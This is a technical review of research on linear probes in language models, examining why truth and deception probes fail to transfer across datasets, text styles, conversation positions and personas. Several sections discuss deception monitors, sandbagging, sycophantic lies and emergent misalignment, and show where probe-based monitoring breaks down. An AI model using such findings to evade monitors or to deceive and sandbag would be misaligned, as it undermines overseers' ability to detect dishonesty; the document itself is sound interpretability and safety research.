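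To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which transferred well, were above 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the paper overstates the result when it calls the low values "near-orthogonal". Cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much the scores dropped.

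### Why orthogonal probes can read the same feature

Suppose two entries of the activation are always equal, both high for true statements and low for false ones. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) read the first and second entries respectively, so they give the same reading on every input even though their cosine similarity is 0. The entries of real activations are highly correlated, so many different probes can fit a dataset about equally well, and small details of the data or fitting method determine which one a researcher gets.

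The choice is even more arbitrary for sparse probes, which use as few entries as possible and so tend to keep only one entry from each correlated group. Azizian and colleagues found that sparse probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their entries. The overlap could be this low even if all the tasks used the same feature.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose a measure that takes these correlations into account. For probes w_A and w_B, it is

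w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. This equals the correlation between the two probes' readings on that dataset, so it is 1 in the example above. It can also expose a misleadingly high cosine. If the first entry has a standard deviation of 0.01, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But their readings have a correlation of −0.98, so they rank most pairs of examples in opposite orders.

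In Llama-3.3-70B, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the two probes was fitted on the test dataset and ranks its examples almost perfectly. Any probe whose readings correlate with that probe's readings will also rank the examples well. Computing the measure also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which are enough to run the transfer test directly.

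Ying and colleagues also provide direct evidence that probes with orthogonal directions can predict the same property. They fitted a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were accurate across the datasets, even though the procedure makes them orthogonal to one another.

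Noise in the fitted directions also lowers cosine similarity. If two probes are the same vector plus independent noise three times as long, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Noise may have had this effect in *Correctness Is a Direction*, by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026). They took the mean difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers as a direction, and used it to pick answers to multiple-choice questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC, a set of science questions, and for high-school biology had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction beat the model's own answer probabilities on biology by 20 percentage points, while the direction fitted on biology didn't beat them at all. Single subjects had only 10 to 30 examples available for fitting, so the biology direction may have been mostly noise.

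The diagonal of a transfer matrix, where each direction is tested on the task it was fitted on, helps explain poor transfer. In three small models tested by Armstrong and colleagues, the ARC direction did 11 to 27 points worse than the answer probabilities on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. In two of these models, a direction fitted on HellaSwag itself also did worse than the probabilities, so this method may just be unsuited to the task. Armstrong and colleagues conclude instead that plausibility and factual correctness have separate directions.

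### A common feature or a sum of separate ones

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one of these transferred well to the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on every one, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones, and that probes fitted on narrow data fail to find it.

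A joint probe can also succeed when the tasks share no truth direction. Suppose activations have two entries, and truth affects only the first in history questions and only the second in arithmetic, with the other entry zero in each case. The probe (1, 1) then works on both tasks, but we have no reason to expect it to work on a third. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up seven separately fitted probes worked about as well as fitting one probe on all seven datasets, as we would expect in such a case. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a sum, which could explain why steering with it made factual answers slightly worse.

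The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found a single direction that worked across all the datasets used to fit it, though in Azizian and colleagues' study it was slightly less accurate than separate probes. Both also found that such directions failed on some new datasets. A truth probe's score on a dataset left out of the fitting is the relevant one for unfamiliar questions.

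A score far below 0.5 can be a sign of shared information. In another of Ying and colleagues' datasets, true statements are labelled as lies because the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A probe fitted on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Because its labels were the opposite of literal truth, this score suggests that the probe had partly learned literal truth, with the sign reversed.

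### Unfamiliar text

A truth probe may also fail because true and false statements become harder to separate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made statements less familiar by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the text was to each model. On simple true-or-false statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for the original text, and the score fell as perplexity rose. The same pattern appeared across all four model families and four datasets they tested, including on exam questions the model had answered correctly.

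Haller and colleagues refitted the probe for each kind of altered text, so they didn't test whether one direction transfers. But their results limit how well it could, because a frozen probe can't be expected to do better than one fitted to the altered text. Where the refitted probe does badly, the frozen one will too, and looking for a better direction won't help because the model no longer represents truth clearly.

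### Properties that accompany truth

A probe can do well on its own dataset by detecting something that only correlates with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared the characters' false answers with the ordinary assistant's true answers. A probe could tell these apart from the difference in prompts alone, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character's prompt.

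In another test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes tested. The second probe in the table comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

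| What the probe was fitted on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

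The first four probes did about equally well with different prompts, but two of them fell below chance when the prompt was the same. All four mostly ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient correct one. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. It differs from the first mainly in that its training data included questions with prompts to answer wrongly, so the correct answer was not always the obedient one. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.98 with the same prompt is evidence of transfer, because its training data contained no characters.

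A probe may still fail to transfer after the known confounds are removed. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds remain. They used single questions, so their results don't cover long conversations, where truth directions can also drift.

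### Reasoning type and task format

Researchers often compare types of reasoning by using a different dataset for each. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested how this affects a linear probe. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets: LogiQA for deduction, ARC for induction and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from only one dataset, so the probe could have been identifying the dataset instead, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents types of reasoning.

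Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. That conclusion is too strong, because their procedure would also remove a genuine reasoning direction. Each dataset contained one type of reasoning, so removing the average differences between datasets also removes those between the three types, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. They acknowledge this problem and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the length.

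The number of options can't be the whole explanation, since the probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, and both have four options. (The paper also reports that a classifier given only the number of options was 33.3% accurate. It should have reached 67%, because αNLI is the only dataset with two options.) A better test would use two datasets for each type of reasoning, fit the probe on one dataset of each type and test it on the others. A probe that had learned only the format of LogiQA should fail to recognise deduction in a different format.

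In a similar comparison of reasoning and factual recall, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) fitted a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separated 200 maths problems from 200 trivia questions of similar length with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier that saw only which words each question contained scored 0.99, so the direction may simply reflect differences in vocabulary between the two sets.

Nabi also tested whether the direction stays the same after further training, since some researchers extract it once and treat it as fixed during reinforcement learning. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, a refitted direction again scored 1.00, but its average cosine similarity with the old one was only about 0.45. As with truth probes, a low cosine doesn't prove that the old direction would fail. Running the frozen probe on the new model would test that directly. Even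 if the old probe failed and needed correcting, the model might still organise the information in much the same way. Leask and Al Moubayed found that when probes transfer poorly from a base model to a fine-tuned one, the cause is sometimes partly a simple transformation of the activations, such as a rotation.

A change of format may also make a direction useless within one model. Armstrong and colleagues used their ARC direction to choose among five answers the model had written to each TriviaQA question. This gave 35.3% accuracy. The model's default answer gave 36.0%, and always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%. They blame the format, because the ARC answers were short and the model's own answers were often full sentences. The questions also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

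### Deception as a direction, a subspace or a cone

If one direction fails to transfer, the property might still have a simple structure that involves several directions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares four accounts of how Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters represent deception:

- Single direction: all deceptive answers differ from honest ones along the same line.
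- Subspace: the differences lie within a small number of dimensions.
- Cone: the differences are mixtures of several directions, each with a positive weight.
- Entropy: the probe only reads how uncertain the model is about its next word.

The probes scored at least 0.998 on the data they were designed for, but failed when the style of the text changed. The paper rejects the entropy explanation because the probes' readings correlated with entropy at 0.45 at most, and removing the part that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. It also rejects the single-direction explanation, because probes didn't transfer between kinds of deception, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the best layer. In addition, a probe limited to the dimension along which the activations varied most scored 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

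The second reason is weak because a linear probe that uses five dimensions still combines them into one direction, as does the full probe that scored 0.998. The comparison shows that the best direction differs from the direction of greatest variation, but does not show that detecting deception requires several directions. The failure to transfer is better evidence that different kinds of deception have different directions.

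The results did not support the subspace account either. For each kind of deception, the researchers tested for dimensions that carried more signal than expected by chance and found none. They conclude that the signal consists of many weak features that are useful only in combination.

A cone is harder to distinguish from a single direction by probing. One probe can detect every mixture of the directions that span the cone if some vector has a positive inner product with all of them, which is the same convex hull condition as for gradients. A probe fitted on one kind of deception could still fail on another, because it may be far from the vector that works for both. So neither poor transfer nor a successful joint probe rules out a cone.

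Fitting the probes on text in several styles helped a lot, raising average AUROC on styles left out of the fitting to 0.98 in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. This result is stronger than the one for the joint truth probes, because the test styles were new. But style is a superficial difference, and success across styles doesn't imply success across kinds of deception.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examined transfer between kinds of deception. A probe fitted on one source of data scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes fitted on each of these targets, using only the 100 dimensions in which the source activations varied most, scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. Those dimensions therefore contained the information needed to detect deception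 in the targets, but the source probe gave them the wrong weights.

The researchers then had a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest readings on each dimension and judge whether they suggested a form of deception that would transfer. On the second insider-trading test, using only the dimensions the model rated highest closed 78% of the gap to the best selection the researchers had found, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. The dimensions the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect superficial features of its training data.

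*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends giving up on a universal deception probe. It found that the instructions used to produce the training data explained 70% of a probe's performance, and that targeting specific kinds of deception improved detection by 20% on average. Specialised probes work best when their users know which kinds of deception to expect.

### Controls for probes

Different controls rule out different explanations for a probe's accuracy. The simplest is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. In Nabi's experiment, a probe fitted on random labels scored 0.48 on held-out questions, so the original score of 1.00 wasn't due to overfitting. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to the format as well as to the property of interest, so it can't show which of the two the probe relies on. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a similar test with p < 0.0002, although it could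 have done so by distinguishing between the datasets.

To address that problem, both classes should have the same prompt, length, number of options and style, as in von Klinski and colleagues' test with a single character's prompt. If some differences can't be removed, researchers can reverse them in a separate test set, so that a probe that relies on the wrong property scores below 0.5 instead of only slightly lower.

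An input baseline measures how well a classifier can predict a property before the model has done any processing. Researchers train the classifier on token embeddings or, as Nabi did, on word counts. If it does almost as well as the probe, the probe's results on that dataset can't show that the model computed the property. Bao and colleagues ran a related control by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes for the truth of statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so their success depended on what the model had learned.

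Fitting a probe on mixed datasets makes it rely less on the quirks of any one of them. At least one dataset should be held out for testing, since a joint probe may just add up separate directions. Fitting two probes on separate halves of the same dataset gives a baseline for the cosine similarity between probes. If the two halves give a similarity of only 0.3, then a similarity of 0.3 between probes for two tasks is no evidence that the tasks use different directions.

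If a nonlinear probe transfers to new datasets where a linear probe fails, the datasets may share a feature that has no single direction, like the circle that represents the days of the week. Azizian and colleagues tried a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a further layer that chose between them. On tasks it wasn't trained on, the mixture did no better than a linear probe, even when they tuned its settings on the target task. Haller and colleagues found that a three-layer network's scores on simple true-or-false statements fell about as steeply with unfamiliar text as a linear probe's.

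## Probes tested at other positions and later in a conversation

Besides trying a probe on new datasets, researchers can test it at another position in the same text, or repeat a question as a conversation gets longer. In both kinds of test, a probe's readings sometimes reverse. A board game provides the clearest example, because researchers can check the right answer at every position.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

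In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. The input doesn't include the board, but the moves determine it. Linear probes did poorly at classifying each square as black, white or empty, while nonlinear probes did well, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

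In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels: "mine" for the discs of the player whose turn it is, "yours" for the opponent's, and "empty".

| Probe | First layer probed | Second layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4% | 88.6% | 98.7% |
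| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.6% |

An accuracy of 75% is about what a probe would get by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so over the 59 moves the model reads, an average of 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. A probe that got the 30 empty squares and half of the 34 discs right would score 73%.

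The colour probes fail because the players alternate. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If the model has a direction for "mine", the reading along it is

reading = c × p.

A black disc that stays on its square therefore reads +1, −1, +1, −1 as the game goes on. The product of reading and colour is c × c × p = p, which averages to zero over the game, so the reading has no correlation with colour, even though it determines the colour at any single position. Giving a linear probe p as well doesn't help, because a disc is black when p and the reading have the same sign, and no straight line separates same-sign pairs from opposite-sign ones, as in the GELU product network. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original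 nonlinear probes did something equivalent.

Nanda also fitted separate colour probes to black's turns and white's turns. Each was nearly perfect on its own turns, and the two directions were almost exact negatives of each other. The probe for black's turns worked fairly well on white's turns once its output was reversed.

The "mine" direction also predicts what the model does. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. The edits also worked in the second half of the game, where the averages were 0.11 and 1.99, although the probes were less accurate near the end. No single direction turns a disc black, because that requires moving the activations towards "mine"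 on black's turns and towards "yours" on white's.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello models and got almost the same probe accuracies. In their eight-layer model, edits to the board state worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probes were near their most accurate there. A linear probe could also read the board in a one-layer model, but editing the board state didn't change that model's moves in the expected way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned the board, with very similar features.

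### Does relabelling rescue the hypothesis?

The new labels turned an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis into one of its best-known successes. Lee and colleagues complain that the hypothesis is hard to refute, and unlimited relabelling would make it impossible to refute. If researchers could reverse any input's label after seeing its reading, every direction with non-zero readings would perfectly represent every two-valued feature.

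The Othello labels are much more constrained. There are more than 10¹⁷ ways to reverse labels across 59 positions, and Nanda and colleagues used the one that follows from the rules, for every square and every game. This choice is natural because swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. The labels then passed two tests that could have failed, one on held-out games and one in the edits. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probes were computing colour from an underlying linear feature, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original paper, expected a truly nonlinear representation.

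The result supports the hypothesis for "mine" and counts against it for "black". Which one counts as the real feature depends partly on how we describe the network. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of a distance. This network represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. But the difference matters to someone who wants to use a probe. A monitor for black discs would be right about half the time unless it also tracked whose turn it was. In Othello, that only requires counting moves. In a language model, the sign of a direction could depend on something much harder to observe, such as who is speaking.

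### Codes that depend on position

In Othello, the relevant position is the one where the researcher reads the activation. A single activation can also store several earlier tokens, each with its own place in a sequence or sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks store them as pairs of a filler, such as the digit 5, and a role, such as "second". Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The network multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r and adds up the results for all pairs:

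h = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i.

Suppose two roles have the vectors r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), and the digits 5 and 1 have the filler vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1). Arranged by role, the sequence "5, 1" becomes (2, 1, 1, −1) and "1, 5" becomes (1, −1, 2, 1). The probe (1, 2, 0, 0) distinguishes the two digits in first place, with readings of 4 for a 5 and −1 for a 1. To distinguish them in second place, we need (0, 0, 1, 2). The two probes are orthogonal, and the first probe's reading doesn't depend on the second digit, even though each digit has the same filler vector in both places.

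A researcher can read role j with a vector u_j whose inner product is 1 with r_j and 0 with every other role vector. Zhang and McCoy call this unbinding. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

A direction shared by all roles can also exist. The probe (1, 2, 1, 2) gives 3 for both sequences, so it detects how many 5s there are but not where they are. In general, this requires a vector with a positive inner product with every role vector, which is the convex hull condition again. Othello colours don't meet this condition because their role is effectively the number p, which is +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half.

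Zhang and McCoy tested their account on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-token sequences. They fitted a filler-role formula, followed by a linear map, to each network's activation, then replaced the real activation with the result. The network still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time. They did the same for language models, using the activation at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The formula explained over 60% of the variance in three language models and over 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. Probes for the subject, verb and object derived from the formula were about as accurate as probes trained separately.

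This is good evidence that the activations are sums of one vector per word and role, but weaker evidence that the roles share filler vectors. In one set of experiments on the language models, each filler vector had 128 entries, although there were only 82 words. With more entries than words, the linear map can assign an unrelated vector to every combination of word and role. A better test is whether the formula predicts combinations missing from its training data. Zhang and McCoy report that it does, in an experiment they call exploratory.

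A probe can also fail at a new position because the information isn't there. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers written with the units first. When the models output one digit at a time, linear probes at the equals sign could decode the units digit of the answer, but their accuracy on the other two digits was near chance. When the models had to output the whole answer as one token, probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. As with new datasets, refitting the probe at the new position helps distinguish missing information from information that is encoded differently.

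### What pooling assumes

A text has many activations but often only one label, so researchers have to decide which activations to give the probe. Let h_t be the activation at token t and w the probe's direction.

| Method | Score | What has to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | w · h at the final token | The code at the final token of every text |
| Mean pooling | w · (average of h_t) | The sign of the reading over most of the text |
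| Per token | w · h_t at each token | The code at every token that gets a score |
| Attention pooling | Σ α_t (v · h_t) | The code at the tokens with large weights α_t |

Mean pooling gives the same result as averaging the readings from every token, so readings that reverse sign from one token to the next cancel out. For example, the average reading along "mine" is close to zero for an Othello disc that never changes colour. A per-token probe requires the most consistency, especially if the researcher gives every token the label of the whole text.

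In attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token. EleutherAI, a research group, computes the weights α_t by applying a softmax to q · h_t plus a term for the token's position, where q is a second learned vector. Its probes can have several heads, each with its own q and v, so a probe can score well even when no single direction works at every position. For example, a probe with two heads could predict Othello colours by using v = w in a head that weights black's turns and v = −w in a head that weights white's turns.

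EleutherAI compared mean-pooled, last-token and attention probes on two small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally did better than the last token on one collection of datasets, which included product reviews and short biographies, but worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly outperformed mean pooling on the first collection, while those with one head had mixed results. On the biographies, a single-head probe gave most weight to gendered words, so it may have relied on a few tokens instead of a property present throughout the text.

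The position at which a probe is read also affects how well it transfers. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes read at the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical with probes read at the end of the sentence. Probes read at that word were 14.0% more accurate on the grammatical phenomenon used to fit them than on others, while the gap was 6.6% for probes read at the end.

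Truth probes have a similar problem in conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes fitted on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Appending a fixed instruction to think about the truths and lies in the conversation improved transfer considerably. The instruction may have caused the model to carry the relevant information forward to the position where the probe is applied. If so, the improvement came partly from changing the activations, and the probe would still work poorly on longer conversations without the instruction.

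### Truth readings over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction still separates true from false answers later in a conversation. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activation at the answer token. Supplying the answers let them examine both true and false ones, regardless of which the model would have chosen.

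They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions, to predict whether an answer was true, and kept the rest for testing. Let φ(q, a) be the regression's score for answer a to question q, before conversion to a probability. They summarise the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where the sum runs over questions. The regression's constant cancels in the subtraction, so a context that shifts all the readings equally leaves the margin unchanged. A negative margin means that false answers score higher than true ones overall. As it is a sum, it doesn't show how many questions have reversed.

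The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions incorrectly. On new science questions, the margin shrank after the user's instruction and became negative after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction had tracked the expected answer, which is normally the true one, so they refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the true answer as true. The new direction ranked true answers above false ones in both contexts, even though the model answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly on opposite day.

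They then tested the refitted direction on longer conversations. One was a published discussion in which a model considers whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had produced the assistant's lines, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had written them. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin became negative in both cases. For generic questions, it stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

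| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Results on the generic questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer that worked best on held-out generic questions, including when they asked those questions after the conversations. The reversals don't depend on that choice, however, because they appeared at nearly every layer where truth was readable, from about layer 24 onwards. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

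Unlike the alternating signs in Othello, these reversals affect only some questions. Correcting them would require knowing which facts the conversation had called into question, so counting turns or reversing the probe's output after a certain point would not work.

### Roles, stories and steering

Replaying another model's words might have put Gemma in an unnatural state. To check, Lampinen and colleagues held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as they could. The readings reversed in much the same way.

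In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin for questions about consciousness swung with the side the model was speaking for, which a lasting change of view would not produce. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies moved the readings much of the way back. It also reduced the margin on generic questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

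Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings on related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model changed them somewhat more. So the topic alone doesn't explain the reversals. It seems to matter whether the assistant makes the claims in its own voice.

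Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model. The directions in the probing experiments come from the answer token, which is too late to influence the answer, so they fitted another direction at the token just before it to predict whether the right answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

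The chakras result refutes the claim that the direction pushes towards "yes" in every context. A researcher who had tested only the consciousness conversation might have wrongly concluded that the direction was safe to use in long contexts. But the experiment doesn't show that the truth direction from the probing experiments affects the model's answers. Lampinen and colleagues note that the two kinds of direction come from different positions and play different roles.

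### A changed belief, a role or a narrow probe

The reversals have at least three possible explanations. The model may have come to represent the false answers as true. The direction may instead track something that usually accompanies truth, such as what the current speaker would say. Or the model may still represent truth along another direction, which a probe fitted on generic questions misses.

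For opposite day, truth could still be read linearly with the refitted direction, so the original probe had been fitted too narrowly and had partly tracked the expected answer. For the conversations, Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the model as playing a role. The two-sided argument and the weak effect of stories support this view. A related possibility is that the direction tracks consistency with the conversation. Once the assistant has claimed to be conscious, "yes" is consistent with what it said before, whether or not it is true.

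Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, controlled for these possibilities. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters and compared false statements the character would have believed, such as Darwin's supposed belief that light travels through an ether, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. If a persona merely made the probe less accurate, scores for both kinds should change equally. Instead, the persona prompt raised the scores of the believed statements relative to the rejected ones for all 15 characters. But the shift was small, and the believed statements didn't reach the range of scores for true statements.

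They also tested whether models stood by the false claims, by presenting a claim as the model's own statement, replying that many experts disagree, and checking whether the model defended it. Models fine-tuned to play a character defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time and the matched false claims 0.5% of the time. A more intensive kind of character training raised the rate for the character's beliefs to 62%. Models with emergent misalignment, which become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, defended false claims 56% of the time. In these models, probe readings for false claims about historical atrocities also moved 28% of the way from false to true, compared with 5% for the character's beliefs after ordinary persona fine-tuning. This kind of test can help distinguish playing a role from a more durable change.

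One of their controls is less convincing because it relies on cosine similarity. They found that the direction separating believed from rejected claims had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, and inferred that the truth probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say. The correlation between the two probes' readings would be a better test, as it is with truth probes for different tasks.

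Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found larger effects from a single sentence telling Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal or conservative. They fitted truth and morality probes without a persona. The linear probes stayed accurate on ordinary statements under both personas, but their readings on disputed political claims changed. For claims popular with liberals, the median probability of truth assigned by the linear probe rose from 86% to 98% under the liberal persona and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. The researchers had specified in advance which side should endorse each claim, so the results are stronger evidence that the readings follow the role than if they had chosen that explanation afterwards.

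They also computed directions for pairs of opposites separately under each persona. The direction from conservative to liberal had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the direction towards "us" under the liberal persona, −0.48 under the conservative one, and close to zero without a persona. Whether "liberal" aligned with "us" therefore depended on the speaker, much as with "black" in Othello. Pooling had little effect on the pattern of differences between personas. The differences measured at the last token had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by averaging over tokens, although averaging roughly halved their size.

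The small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found seem to conflict with the reversals in the other two studies. The type of claim may explain part of the difference. A model's training data contains overwhelming evidence that there is no ether, while people dispute the political claims and the questions about machine consciousness. This can't explain everything, since the chakra questions also reversed. The studies also used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at the model's own "yes" or "no" after a long exchange, where the truth of a claim is especially hard to separate from the answer that fits the role.

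Lampinen and colleagues fitted their directions only on generic questions, so their probes may have been too narrow. Researchers could check this by fitting one direction on topic-related questions from many conversations, including some where the assistant defends the truth and some where it defends a falsehood, and then testing it on new conversations about new topics. If the direction ranked true answers above false ones there, the model would have kept a shared truth direction that the earlier probes missed. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might represent truth nonlinearly or might no longer represent it separately from the assistant's role.

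## Steering and ablation tested across inputs

A probe can transfer well to new inputs even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects, and a vector that strongly changes the output may be a poor probe. Testing a direction's effect on the output requires an intervention, such as steering or ablation. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. For a unit vector v, it replaces the activation h with h − (v · h)v.

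### When the best probe is a poor steering vector

Let c be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let n be unrelated noise with a standard normal distribution, and let the activation be (c + n, n). The two entries are correlated because both contain n. Suppose the later layers add them, so the output is c + 2n. The network uses c, since changing a false statement into a true one raises the output by 2.

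| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Change in output per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 100% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 84% | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 69% | 1.41 |

The best probe, (1, −1), subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves c. But steering along (1, −1) raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. The best steering direction, (1, 1), is the worst of the three probes. The difference between the average true and average false activations, which many steering studies use, points along (1, 0), between the other two directions.

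Ablating (1, −1) doesn't change the output either, because it sets both entries to n + c/2 and their sum is still c + 2n. In general, if the output is u · h, ablating a unit vector v changes it by −(v · h)(v · u), which is zero if either the reading, v · h, or the steering effect, v · u, is zero. The network may therefore still use the concept even when neither steering nor ablation along a probe's direction has any effect.

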